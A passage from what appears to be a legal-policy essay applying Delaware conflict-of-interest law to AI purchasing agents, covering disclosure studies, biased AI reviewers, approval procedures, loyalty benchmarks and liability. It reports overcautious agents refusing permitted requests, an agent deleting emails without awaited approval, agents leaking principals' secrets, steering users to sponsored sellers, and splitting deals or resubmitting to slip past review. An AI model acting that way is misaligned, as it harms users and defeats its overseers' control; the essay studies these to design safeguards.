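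Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge research suggesting that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the harm, but reply that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave the advisers in a coin-jar experiment reputations to protect, and suggest that competition for clients may make mandatory disclosure unnecessary. Reputation is a weaker safeguard with AI agents, because users who never learn about a cheaper offer can't punish the agent that hid it.

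An AI agent need not react to disclosure as the student advisers did, since the company can keep it from knowing what the user has read. But if warnings made users buy fewer sponsored products, the company could respond by telling the agent to push them harder. A reviewer should therefore compare the agent's instructions before and after a disclosure rule takes effect.

In e-book experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book after a chatbot had promoted it, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page. Among people who were warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The difference between 55.5% and 61.2% was not statistically significant.

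Even these people don't seem to have fully taken in the warning. After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share who preferred their book to $1 fell by about five percentage points, as it did among people who had received no warning. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't conclude that the chatbot was biased.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that more detailed disclosure worked better. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Without any disclosure, people moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying the content came from AI made no meaningful difference, which isn't surprising, since nearly everyone already knew. People moved only 6.3 points in a third group that also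 saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

The comparison with the e-book experiment is loose, because people may defend their political opinions more than their taste in books. Still, it suggests that a disclosure such as "this company earns 5% from the seller and told the agent to favor it" would work better than the word "sponsored." *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites research by Farmer and Harding that is consistent with this, finding that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products an AI recommends.

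Half of the chatbot's influence remained even after the fullest disclosure, though, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that disclosures may become less effective as people get used to them. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) adds that a disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike what they learn. The request for approval should therefore include at least the best competing offer, so that a manager can compare $47,000 with $52,000 without having to estimate how biased the agent is.

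### When the approver is another model

Companies will often want a second model to approve an agent's purchases, because it costs little and can review every offer at any hour. Delaware law disqualifies directors from giving independent approval if they have relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Applying that standard to a model requires knowing which relationships impair a model's objectivity.

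The clearest problem is a model that reviews its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Each ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers came first in less than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found almost the opposite. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognize. When the judges didn't know which model had made a selection, their preference for their own disappeared and even reversed slightly. When the researchers added labels, judges scored selections higher when they were labeled as their own and lower when they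 were labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them.

One way to reconcile these results is that a model rates writing and reasoning like its own more highly, and that a label adds a further bias. An agent's choice of supplier is more like a selection from a list than a medical answer. The reviewer should therefore see the company's requirements and the original offers, but not the agent's name or its written case for the purchase. Withholding the written case would also keep a persuasive but false explanation from influencing the reviewer.

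The evidence about related models is more mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge preferred Gemma's output 3.8 percentage points more often than judges from other families did. A Llama judge preferred Llama's output 2.6 points more often than the others did, while a Qwen judge preferred Qwen's 2.8 points less often. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that such comparisons can confuse bias with quality, since a judge may prefer its own family's output because it is better. It also cites research in which judges favored models that behaved like them, which suggests that a reviewer from a different company isn't automatically independent.

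A reviewer with no favorites can still make the same mistakes as the agent. Nearly every model promoted the lenders in the payday loan test, so one of these models would be a poor check on another. The planted hints in Young's study swayed all 12 models, changing their answers between 20% and 45% of the time on average. A fake endorsement on a seller's website might likewise fool both the agent and its reviewer.

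Suppose an agent proposes ten bad purchases to a reviewer that generally catches 80% of bad purchases. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, about two of the ten will get through. But if six of the ten result from a weakness the reviewer shares, it will miss all six and about one of the other four. It would then stop only about three of the ten, despite its 80% overall rate.

| Tie between reviewer and agent | Main danger | Treatment |
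|---|---|---|
| Same model | It prefers its own work and repeats its own mistakes | Never count its approval |
| Same developer | Similar training, and perhaps the same commercial interest | Do not count its approval if the developer has a stake in the deal |
| Overlapping training data | Shared blind spots | Allow it, but test the reviewer on purchases with known faults |
| Same paymaster | The company behind the agent can pick a lenient reviewer | Let the customer choose the reviewer |

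A strict rule against overlapping training data would disqualify almost every reviewer, because most large models are trained on much of the same public text. It is more practical for the customer to test the reviewer by mixing some deliberately bad purchases into its work and counting how many it approves, especially among those the agent failed to catch.

In Delaware, an interested person's nomination of a director is not by itself evidence of a conflict. Whoever pays for an AI reviewer deserves more suspicion. Someone who nominates a director can't be sure how she will vote, but a developer can test fifty candidate reviewers on last year's purchases and offer its customers the one that approved the most. That reviewer's instructions would look normal, because nobody would have told it to be lenient.

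### Consent, refusal and timing

A company can most easily get approval through a clause in its terms of service saying that the agent may favor the company's partners. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, examined the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty and that they generally made users responsible for relying on the output. Promising users little is different from claiming that they have approved every future conflict. Delaware's statute requires approvers to know the material facts about the deal in question, and a user who accepts the terms at signup can't know which hotel will pay a commission months later.

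An agent can give this sort of consent on the user's behalf. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a user may give an agent enough freedom to accept a website's terms without pausing. If those terms disclose that the website ranks hotels by commission, the user has formally agreed to a conflict of interest that no person has read about.

A specific request for approval is better if the agent waits for the answer. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which a security researcher at Meta told her agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails without it. Delaware courts expect a committee to have real power to reject a deal, and for an AI agent this power has to be enforced by technical means. For example, a payment system that will not release money without the manager's approval works even if the agent forgets its instructions.

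An agent can also unintentionally make refusal difficult. If it cancels the old transcription service first and asks for approval of the new one an hour before the next sales call, the manager will probably say yes whatever the price. She is then in much the same position as Saba's stockholders when they voted on the merger. The agent should have to ask while the existing arrangement is still in place, and her silence shouldn't count as approval.

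More commonly, people click "approve" out of habit. A manager who spent two minutes on each of 200 requests a day would need almost seven hours, so she will spend a few seconds on each. The company can measure how closely she reads by occasionally sending her a purchase she should refuse. If she approves nine out of ten of those, her approval of real purchases gives the company very little protection. The remedy is to send her fewer requests. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require consent for certain high-stakes actions, such as financial ones, but not for every action.

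Someone has to decide in advance which actions need approval, because an agent that decides after seeing the offers can treat its developer's product as routine, much as a controlling stockholder might add a safeguard only when it suits him. In Greenwood's framework, the user sets the rules beforehand in a file that includes spending limits, approved sellers and exclusions. In a trial with an older model, GPT-4o mini, 33 of 40 responses to consumer requests met the framework's overall standard. In most of the failures, the agent was too cautious and declined tasks that the file allowed. The trial also included seven business requests. Only three scenarios in the whole trial involved payments from a seller, and the model passed all three, but that is too few to show much.

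The same trial shows that a user's confirmation can mean little. The model passed one of the checks whenever it offered the user a chance to confirm, which it did in all 47 scenarios. Asking "Would you like me to proceed?" is enough to pass that check, even if the user knows nothing about a commission.

Greenwood based this check on § 10(b) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted. The section lets an individual undo some transactions that result from her own error in dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. Suppose she mistakenly orders 100 toner cartridges instead of 10 from a seller's automated system, which never shows her the order before charging her. She can cancel if she tells the seller promptly, returns the cartridges and hasn't benefited from them.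 Greenwood notes that a company generally can't take this right away by contract.

Greenwood also suggests that § 10(b) may apply when a user's own agent buys something without asking her to confirm, depending on the state and the transaction. That seems doubtful in many cases, because the mistake would be the agent's, not hers, and the seller's website may have offered a confirmation page that the agent clicked through. The section also covers only errors. In the $450 purchase, the user received the item she asked for, so she would have no error to correct.

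Whatever the law requires, it is still good to design agents so that users can correct them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* proposes that agents explain their actions both before and after they act, so that users can stop or reverse mistakes. Because a model's explanation of its own behavior may not be accurate, the explanation should consist mainly of facts that a program can check, such as the price, the seller, the commission and the best alternative.

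### Which approvals should restore deference

A person's approval should restore deference if she is the principal or works for the principal, knows about the tie and the competing offers, and has enough time to consider them. She must also be able to refuse without losing something she already had. If the transcription manager still picks the $52,000 service under those conditions, perhaps because her staff like it, the developer shouldn't have to prove that the price was fair. If the developer turns out to have hidden a cheaper offer, it should lose that protection, as the directors of Whole Earth did after misleading their stockholders.

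Approval by a separately built model deserves less weight. The studies of AI judges mostly concern written answers and stories, so they don't show how well such a model would catch a conflicted purchase. The older Delaware cases offer a reasonable compromise, since a committee's approval in those cases shifted the burden of proof without ending the review. If the customer chose the model and it did well at catching the planted bad purchases, the customer would have to show an approved deal was unfair. Otherwise the developer would still have to show the deal was fair. A good record on real purchases could later justify giving the model's approval more weight.

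A deal should get the same level of review even if the agent vouches for it, a second copy of the same model approves it, a clause in the terms of service allows it, or the user clicks to accept it without thinking. A company might still use a second copy to catch arithmetic mistakes, since that costs almost nothing, but it shouldn't be able to cite the copy's approval as a reason for less scrutiny.

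## Sorting an agent's actions into light and strict review

A company whose AI purchasing agent takes 10,000 actions a day can't ask a manager to approve them all or make the developer prove that each one was fair. It needs a rule for deciding which actions get light review and which get strict review. Delaware law contains most of the elements of such a rule, but courts apply them one lawsuit at a time, after a stockholder has complained. The procedure below, which no court or legislature has adopted, adapts that doctrine to software that acts all day.

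1. Check that the agent has authority for the action. If it doesn't, it must ask.
2. Check the action against a short list of banned actions, such as changing its own permissions or deleting its logs, and refuse anything on the list.
3. Compare the action with the register of interests. If nothing matches, let the action go ahead and log it.
4. If something matches, tell a person with no stake in the deal about the tie and the best competing offer, and wait for approval.
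5. If nobody suitable can approve the action, hold it until the developer or deployer proves that it is fair. Without that proof, refuse it.

| Proposed action | Step that decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A $14,000 forklift, when the agent's limit is $10,000 | 1 | The agent asks for authority |
| Switching off a monitoring tool to finish a task sooner | 2 | Refused |
| $180 of printer paper from a supplier with no listed ties | 3 | Bought and logged |
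| The developer's transcription service for $52,000 | 4 | A manager sees the tie and the $47,000 offer, then decides |
| $900 of extra computing for the agent itself, with no manager available | 5 | Held until the developer shows that the price and the need are genuine |

An ordinary program, not the agent, should carry out the first three steps.

Authority comes first for much the same reason that Delaware courts ask whether directors had the legal power to act before asking whether they used it loyally. It is also easy to check, since a program can compare an amount with a limit. But limits can change while the agent is working. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) reports results from SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the test that looks for breaches of duty in bargaining agents' logs. In 30% of its situations, the simulated principal tightened the agent's limit mid-negotiation. Of the agreements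 that agents reached after such a change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. The program should therefore check authority again just before the agent pays or signs.

The banned list comes before any question of fairness, though a supervisor can still authorize a specific action in advance.

An action that passes the third step gets light review, the agent's equivalent of the business judgment rule. The log should keep whatever a reviewer would need to rerun the decision, in case someone later discovers a tie missing from the register.

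The last step differs most from the Delaware version. Directors who skip independent approval complete the deal and defend its fairness in court, perhaps years later. A company can instead hold an agent's purchase until it has evidence that the deal is fair, such as the prices that similar customers pay without using the agent. The drawback is that a discount will sometimes expire in the meantime. Erickson proposes similar options for chatbots, which would have to disclose a conflict, eliminate it or treat it as a reason to refuse service. For a purchasing agent, eliminating the conflict may be simplest, if the company can give that one choice to an agent whose developer has nothing to sell.

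Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* sorts agents' tasks by how much could go wrong. It rates asking about an account as medium risk, making a purchase as medium to high, and returning a product as high, because a return involves refund rules and several companies' records. On that scale, returning a $30 pair of shoes ranks above buying the $450 item from a seller with a secret deal. But sorting by conflict of interest alone would let an agent make a ruinous purchase from a seller it has no ties to. A good procedure needs to consider both the potential harm and the conflict of interest.

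### A general duty and specific rules

Designers had tried to turn fiduciary law into a checklist before agents began spending money. In 2023, Benthall and Shekman published a set of questions, in six steps, for designing a fiduciary AI system or auditing an existing one:

1. In what context does the system work, and what roles and norms does that context have?
2. Who are its principals, and do some have priority over others?
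3. How does the designer assess their interests?
4. If there are several principals, how does the designer combine their interests?
5. Is the system loyal to those interests?
6. How much care does the context require?

The answers to the early questions affect the later ones. For instance, a medical system's principals are its patients, so it may owe them more than obedience, while the technicians who operate it only need it to follow instructions.

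For the fifth step, Benthall and Shekman borrow the "loyalty two-step" from writing on privacy law. The designer starts from a general duty not to build a system that conflicts with the principals' best interests, then adds specific rules for the context, such as collecting only the data the system needs or avoiding screens that trick people into agreeing. Trust law similarly pairs a general duty of prudence with a specific rule that trustees invest according to modern portfolio theory.

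Specific rules are easy to check, but a company can obey them all and still betray its users. A general duty covers situations that nobody foresaw, but somebody has to judge each case. The sorting procedure uses the register and the banned list as its specific rules and applies the general duty through fairness review. Without fairness review, deployers would benefit from arranging deals that match no entry in the register. The register is still needed because reviewers would otherwise have to judge every purchase.

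Parts of the 2023 procedure are out of date. Benthall and Shekman devote much of the paper to learning a mathematical objective from people's behavior, stated preferences or reported well-being, and they warn that people often choose things that are bad for them. Current agents understand ordinary requests without a purpose-built objective. The procedure also applies to a whole system, at the design stage or in an audit, and doesn't sort the system's individual actions.

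Whether approval clears a conflict depends partly on who the principal is. Suppose an employee asks the company's agent for a laptop, and it proposes an expensive one made by the agent's own developer. The employee may gladly approve, but the company is the principal and pays for the laptop, so her approval shouldn't clear the conflict unless the company has authorized her to clear such conflicts.

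### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing an action before it happens is worthwhile, on average, when

*p · d · L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f · V*

The left side is the expected saving. It is the product of *p*, the chance that the action is disloyal; *d*, the share of disloyal actions that a review catches; and *L*, the loss from a disloyal action. The right side is the expected cost. It is *c*, the cost of the review itself, plus the product of 1 − *p*, the chance that the action is sound; *f*, the share of sound actions that a review wrongly blocks; and *V*, the value lost when that happens.

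Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and 200 of them match the register. Reviews cost $2 each, catch 80% of disloyal actions and wrongly block 5% of sound ones. A disloyal action costs $500, and blocking a sound one costs $40. These figures and the chances of disloyalty in the table are invented.

| | Matched actions | Unmatched actions |
|---|---|---|
| Number per day | 200 | 9,800 |
| Chance of disloyalty | 5% | 0.1% |
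| Expected saving per review | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| Expected cost per review | $3.90 | $4.00 |
| Net result per review | $16.10 gain | $3.60 loss |
| Net result per day if all are reviewed | $3,220 gain | about $35,260 loss |

Reviewing an action breaks even when the chance that it is disloyal is about 1%, so the register can be quite crude and still be useful. If only 2% of matched actions were disloyal, reviewing them would still gain an average of about $4 per action.

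On the same figures, the unmatched group is so much larger that it contains as many disloyal actions as the matched group, about ten a day in each. Reviewing only the matched actions stops eight of the twenty, and the other twelve cost the company about $5,900 a day. Reviewing the unmatched actions as well would save about $3,900 of that but cost about $39,200. The company should therefore tolerate most of the disloyalty unless it can find a much cheaper kind of review.

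If the other figures stay fixed, reviewing an unmatched action becomes worth the cost once the possible loss exceeds about $5,000. That threshold is too low for most large purchases, because they take longer to review and cost more to block by mistake. If a review costs $20 and wrongly blocking a purchase costs $400, the threshold rises to about $50,000.

The figures so far assume that the register catches every conflict. Suppose instead that it misses a quarter of them, so that 50 of the 200 conflicted actions join the unmatched group. The chance of disloyalty in that group rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%. A routine action with $500 at stake still isn't worth reviewing, but the threshold for reviewing large purchases falls from $50,000 to about $40,000.

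This calculation optimistically assumes that the missing conflicts are spread evenly over purchases of all sizes. A company has more reason to hide a tie worth $50,000 than one worth $5. If 1% of the large unmatched purchases were disloyal, reviewing one with $50,000 at stake would gain about $360. Even a one in 100,000 chance of losing $20 million would justify spending more than $100 on a review. The company therefore needs a size limit above which it reviews every action, even if nothing matches.

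Reviewing large purchases also catches honest mistakes, which the formula leaves out and may well be more common than disloyalty. Delaware law has a rough counterpart in *Van Gorkom*, where directors with no conflict still lost the business judgment rule's protection because they approved the company's sale after two hours of deliberation.

The chance of disloyalty is the hardest figure to find. A company can estimate it by reviewing a random sample of finished purchases overnight. This review doesn't hold up any purchases, so it costs only the $2 per purchase. In a sample of 1,000 unmatched purchases, a reviewer who detects 80% of disloyal purchases would find about one if the true rate were 0.1%, and about eight if it were 1%. For $2,000, the company would learn roughly whether its rate was above or below the break-even point. Sampling would be less reliable for rare, very large purchases,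 because there might be only a few each year.

### How well disloyalty can be scored

Any estimate of the detection rate depends on recognizing disloyalty. In the Loyal Agent Evals trial of GPT-4o mini, Greenwood tried to recognize it by comparing the agent's visible behavior with a written contract listing its duties and with the user's file of limits.

Seven rule-based checks tested, for example, whether a seller's payments influenced a recommendation. An AI judge then worked in two stages. One model recorded simple facts, such as whether the agent had disclosed a conflict, and another scored the answer from 0 to 1 against a description of a good one.

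The judge passed all the business answers but failed seven of the 40 consumer ones, mainly for excessive caution. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the agent replied that valuations were outside its authority. It also refused to recommend a restaurant because its instructions listed only Apple and Amazon as approved sellers. Greenwood attributes the caution to instructions full of warnings about duty, and recommends telling agents just as clearly what they should do.

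Seven failures in 40 is a rate of 17.5%. If a reviewer wrongly blocked sound actions that often, the break-even chance of disloyalty in the earlier example would rise from about 1% to 2.2%.

The model's perfect score in the three scenarios with a conflict of interest is weak evidence, since a model that failed 30% of the time would still pass all three about a third of the time. One of the passes also looks generous. When the user wanted a television, the agent didn't explicitly disclose its affiliate ties, as a good answer would have. Its answer still passed both the conflict check and the judge, which gave it 0.50.

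In another scenario, a user asked which project management tool to sign up for, and a good answer would have mentioned any referral deal, such as a 5% commission from one of the sellers. But nobody had tagged the commission in the scenario's data, so the conflict check didn't apply. An earlier version of the software recorded a pass with the note "No compensation detected." Greenwood changed the result to "not applicable," which is more accurate. A register also misses any conflict that nobody has entered, so a company shouldn't record "no match" as "no conflict."

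Larger tests appeared later in 2026, but they mostly examine how agents treat an outside party they are negotiating with. Liu's benchmark has 252 bargaining situations, each played under seven tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. A program computes all the headline scores without an AI judge. To succeed, an agent must reach the right outcome without breaching its duties of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Seventeen open-weight models succeeded in between 6% and 75% of the scenarios they faced, while a simple rule-based agent succeeded in 92%.

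Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach, so a completed deal is poor evidence of loyalty. Most breaches did not involve a bad price, and nearly every model revealed the principal's limit more often than it exceeded it. When Liu added one sentence to the rule-based agent's messages that revealed the limit, the agent's share of the available gain fell from 70% to zero, because the scripted opponent offered exactly the limit and wouldn't move. Liu notes that real AI opponents often fail to exploit such information, so this is close to a worst case.

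Scoring by program is consistent but sometimes wrong. Liu had to revise the rules after an early version flagged agents for revealing their limit when they were only repeating an offer that happened to equal it. The program also misses secrets that an agent reveals by paraphrasing them.

Liu also tried a guard that resembles the first step of the sorting procedure, a program that checked binding actions for authority. On one model, Qwen3.5-9B, it stopped nearly all the unauthorized agreements. It didn't stop the agent from revealing secrets, because it never read the messages, and the overall success rate did not change significantly. A company should expect its own authority check to be reliable only within a similarly narrow area.

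A reviewer can always catch more disloyalty by blocking more actions. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) addresses a version of this problem in agents themselves with PrincipalBench, a 75-item benchmark. It tests whether an agent keeps its principal's secrets and holds its position under pressure, but it also includes reasonable requests from the principal so that an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

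Li and Shi compared 13 models, nine of which failed in fewer than 20% of trials. Three failed in more than half, almost entirely by ignoring legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of trials. They leaked a secret in only 3%. Li and Shi then tried better instructions and additional training. Both methods reduced one kind of failure but increased the other, and they concluded that the trade-off is probably a structural limit. When Liu used their instructions on Qwen3.5-9B, it breached its duties less often but reached agreement in only 26% of scenarios, down from 59%.

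A later result suggests that loyalty doesn't always have to make an agent less useful. Huang and colleagues ran their trained version of Qwen3-4B on PrincipalBench. It missed legitimate instructions 11.1% of the time, compared with 41.7% before training, and its leak rate fell slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%. Their training rewarded progress on the task as well as secrecy, which may explain why the model didn't learn to refuse everything. The result comes from only one small model.

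If AI reviewers face a similar trade-off, a company shouldn't choose a reviewer by its detection rate alone. In the earlier example, a stricter reviewer that caught 95% of disloyal actions but wrongly blocked 30% of sound ones would gain about $10.35 per matched action, compared with $16.10 for the more lenient reviewer.

AI judges also disagree with people and with one another. Huang and colleagues had four people rate 120 test cases. The human ratings correlated with the AI judge's scores at 0.93 for whether an agent's reasons rested on proper evidence, 0.78 for leaked information and 0.74 for progress on the task. Replacing the judge with a different model left the tested models in the same order but shifted their scores. A company could still use the scores to choose between two agents, but if its reviewer blocked everything above a fixed score, it would have to reset the cutoff whenever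 it changed the reviewer's model.

Agreement between judges can be misleading too. Li and Shi found that three AI judges agreed perfectly on 60 cases, but the study used only cases selected as clearly good or clearly bad. *The Stability Trap* (2026) cites research in which models' accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs, even on the settings meant to make them most consistent. Such variation matters if an agent can resubmit a purchase that a reviewer has refused. If a reviewer catches 80% of disloyal purchases and each verdict is independent, an agent that submits one up to three times has about a 49% chance of getting it approved. The program should return the original verdict unless something about the purchase has changed.

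None of these results gives a detection rate for self-dealing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes plans that could help, including an AI judge that uses a handbook of loyalty rules to look for risks in agents' interactions, and a neutral service that would rate agents on their duties and performance. For now, a company would have to rely on its own tests with planted purchases.

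### Splitting a deal into harmless steps

A procedure that assesses each action separately can miss a deal that the agent splits across several. Suppose the agent buys its developer's transcription service through a reseller that isn't in the register. Over a year, the service costs $5,000 more than the cheapest offer. If the register misses a quarter of conflicts, that overpayment is enough to justify a $2 review even without a match. But the agent signs up month by month, so each payment is about $4,333 and includes only $417 of overpayment, which is too little to justify a review.

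Splitting a decision into separate actions can also hide an advantage for the agent's developer. On Monday the agent writes the company's requirements for sales software and includes a file format that only the developer's product supports. On Wednesday it compares three products and rejects two because they lack that format. On Friday it buys the remaining product from a reseller. Monday's action isn't a purchase, Wednesday's comparison applies the same requirements to every product, and Friday's seller has no listed tie to the developer. A reviewer would have to see all three actions together to notice that the agent had steered the company to its developer's product.

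This can happen without a deliberate plan, because agents routinely break work into steps and hand some to helper agents, and many software companies bill monthly.

Courts have long dealt with people who split transactions. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in another business. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, it transferred them to a new company, which dissolved within days and passed the shares to her. Each step fit the tax law's rules for reorganizations, but the US Supreme Court considered the steps together. It found that the new company had no business purpose, and Gregory had to pay the tax.

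Later tax cases developed this approach into the step transaction doctrine. Courts may treat several steps as one if the parties intended them from the start to reach a single result, if the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones, or if the first step committed the parties to the last. The Delaware Court of Chancery has borrowed these tests for corporate disputes. Fairness review reaches a similar result without these tests, because *Weinberger* requires courts to examine a deal's timing, structure, negotiation and price together, so a controlling stockholder can't win by defending each piece separately.

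Delaware courts don't always combine the steps, though. In *Hariton v. Arco Electronics* (1963), a company sold its assets for another company's shares and then dissolved. The result was much like a merger, except that stockholders had no right to have a court appraise their shares. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed it because the statute permitted each step. In 2011 the same court, applying New York law to Liberty Media's bonds, declined to add together four deals over about seven years in which the company parted with businesses, because each had its own commercial reason and they were not parts of one plan.

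For an AI agent, the simplest protection is to group related actions. The program that checks purchases can total the commitments for each product over a year, whoever sells it. The monthly subscriptions would then count as one $52,000 purchase with $5,000 at stake. The program can also label every action with the request that led to it, so a reviewer looking at Friday's purchase would also see Monday's requirements and Wednesday's comparison.

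The reviewer can test whether an early step would have been pointless without a later one, whereas a court has to infer this from documents and testimony. She can rerun Monday's task with the developer's product removed from the market. If the agent usually stops asking for the unusual file format, the requirement probably existed for the sake of the purchase. If it keeps asking, perhaps because the company's old recordings use that format, the requirement was probably genuine.

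Grouping actions too broadly would subject routine purchases to strict review. Nearly everything an office agent buys helps run the office, and a yearly total would flag even a satisfactory paper supplier that the company uses every week. The company can approve regular suppliers once, up to an annual limit, and review them again if the price or terms change. It also shouldn't let the agent decide how its actions are grouped, because the agent could file a purchase and the requirements for it under different tasks.

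## Who owes the duty and what enforces it

A company that uses an agent to buy its own supplies has a strong incentive to catch disloyal purchases. The company that built the agent may earn commissions on those purchases, so it needs outside pressure to review them strictly. Human fiduciaries face that pressure because a court can order them to pay.

### What a disloyal fiduciary can lose

Most people who break a legal duty pay for the harm they caused, but Cheong and colleagues note in their summary of American agency law that a principal can also claim any profit a disloyal agent made from the breach. Charles Guth, for example, had to hand his Pepsi shares over to Loft. In *Brophy v. Cities Service* (1949), the Delaware Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed without requiring the company to show that it had lost anything. An employee had allegedly bought the company's stock because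 he knew the company was about to buy it too.

Suppose a seller pays the company behind a shopping agent $20 on each of 100,000 purchases. In 60,000 of them the seller was the cheapest anyway, and in the other 40,000 the user overpaid by $25. Compensating those users would take $1 million of the company's $2 million in commissions, while making it give up its profit would take the full $2 million. But even giving up the profit removes the temptation only if disloyalty is likely to be found out. If users can prove it in only one purchase in ten, the company keeps $1.8 million.

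A court can also cancel a disloyal deal, though the Tesla case shows how hard that becomes once one side has done the work. With AI agents, cancellation may also depend on the seller's role. Cancelling a purchase is fair if the seller developed the agent or paid the developer for preferential treatment. But a seller who knew nothing about the conflict can usually keep the sale, so the user would have to claim against the company behind the agent.

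Directors who have harmed their company are unlikely to make it sue them. A stockholder can therefore sue on the company's behalf, as Harry Lewis did in *Aronson*. Any money recovered goes to the company, so a small stockholder gains almost nothing directly, and lawyers' fees are the main reason these lawsuits happen. In *Southern Peru*, the judgment was about $2 billion with interest, and the stockholder's lawyers received more than $300 million of it.

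The closest equivalent for an agent's users is a class action, which terms of service often forbid. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, because users can't see that an agent has steered them and each usually loses little.

Stockholders can also investigate before they sue. Under § 220 of Delaware's corporation law, a stockholder with a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing can inspect company records. The 2025 act that rewrote § 144 also narrowed this right, mainly to formal documents such as board minutes and materials given to directors, so stockholders will now see fewer emails. For an AI agent, the useful records would be its log, its hidden instructions and the company's contracts with sellers. A user may be able to get the log but can rarely get the other two, and without them the other remedies are hard to use.

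### Who stands behind the software

Cheong and colleagues point out that agency law relies on people's fear of losing things such as assets, reputation or freedom, and that AI agents have none of these to lose. This is one of their reasons for concluding that AI agents are not ready to be agents in the legal sense.

Making a company pay is the obvious remedy, but it may be unclear which company is responsible. One company may train the model, another run it on its servers, and a third build it into a shopping app, while the user writes the request. The $450 purchase could result from the app's instructions, the model's training or an outside tool that listed a paid offer first. Cheong and colleagues warn that without internal logs, a court may be unable to tell whether a company was careless, knowingly took a risk or made a deliberate trade-off.

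Employers are normally liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs. Cheong and colleagues think this rule fits AI agents badly, because courts decide what falls within the job by looking at things like personal motives and drunkenness. Courts could instead treat everything an agent does as part of its job, since it has no private life. That rule would be simple, but it would make a company fully liable even when an outsider hijacked its agent despite the company's reasonable precautions.

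Lee makes a related criticism in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*. Agency law assumes that an agent acts for a principal, and Lee argues that it lacks the tools to deal with the developer's role in a transaction between the user and a third party.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address the software's lack of motives in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that the law should judge what AI programs do by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use them responsible. Replacing a human agent with a program shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care. On this view, the company behind the $450 purchase shouldn't escape a duty that would have bound a human buyer.

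This argument doesn't require anyone to decide whether an agent wants anything, much as Delaware's definition of a material interest doesn't require a court to determine what a director was thinking. The argument doesn't settle how several companies should share the blame.

Riedl and Desai are more optimistic about agency law. They note that lawyers and computer scientists have both studied how to get an agent to follow incomplete instructions, and they treat loyalty and disclosure as gaps that developers can fill. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they add that software is in some ways easier to control than people, because an agent must act through other programs, which can reject its requests. They also oppose making AI agents legal persons.

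Like Cheong and colleagues, Riedl and Desai want people to remain responsible and see a role for technical controls. The two groups differ mainly over how much of existing agency law will carry over to software. Riedl and Desai's approach seems strongest when an agent exceeds its authority, since a payment system can easily block a $600 purchase when the limit is $500. It is weaker against the $450 purchase, which was within the limit, because the company that would have to install the control earns the commission.

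Kolt doubts that economists' usual remedies for agency problems (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on AI agents. An AI agent doesn't respond to a bonus as an employee does, its decisions may be hard to interpret, and it can act faster than anyone can watch. By the time a court intervenes, the agent may have repeated the same disloyal act thousands of times. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to allocate liability for them.

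The objection about speed is weaker when the duty falls on a company, because an investigator can find a commission agreement through its signatures and payments without tracing each purchase. The objection about opacity is harder to answer when the disloyalty comes from training, because there may be no agreement to find. An investigator would then need to test the model, for example by rerunning purchases with the sellers' names changed.

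Another possibility is to give the software assets of its own that it could lose. Rhee (2026) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that AI systems that manage businesses would first have to be capable of legal personhood. Owners could then contract for fiduciary duties, monitor the AI and keep the power to remove it. That might suit a business whose owners watch closely. It could leave consumers worse off, because a developer could give its agent $1,000 and let the agent, rather than the developer, be liable for $1 million of overpayments.

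### A duty on developers and deployers

Genasci Smith and colleagues would have Congress place a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. They argue that a duty on the software itself would be unenforceable. The companies would have at least four obligations:

- to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees;
- to keep the agent from steering users toward the company's own or its partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests;
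- to use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else; and
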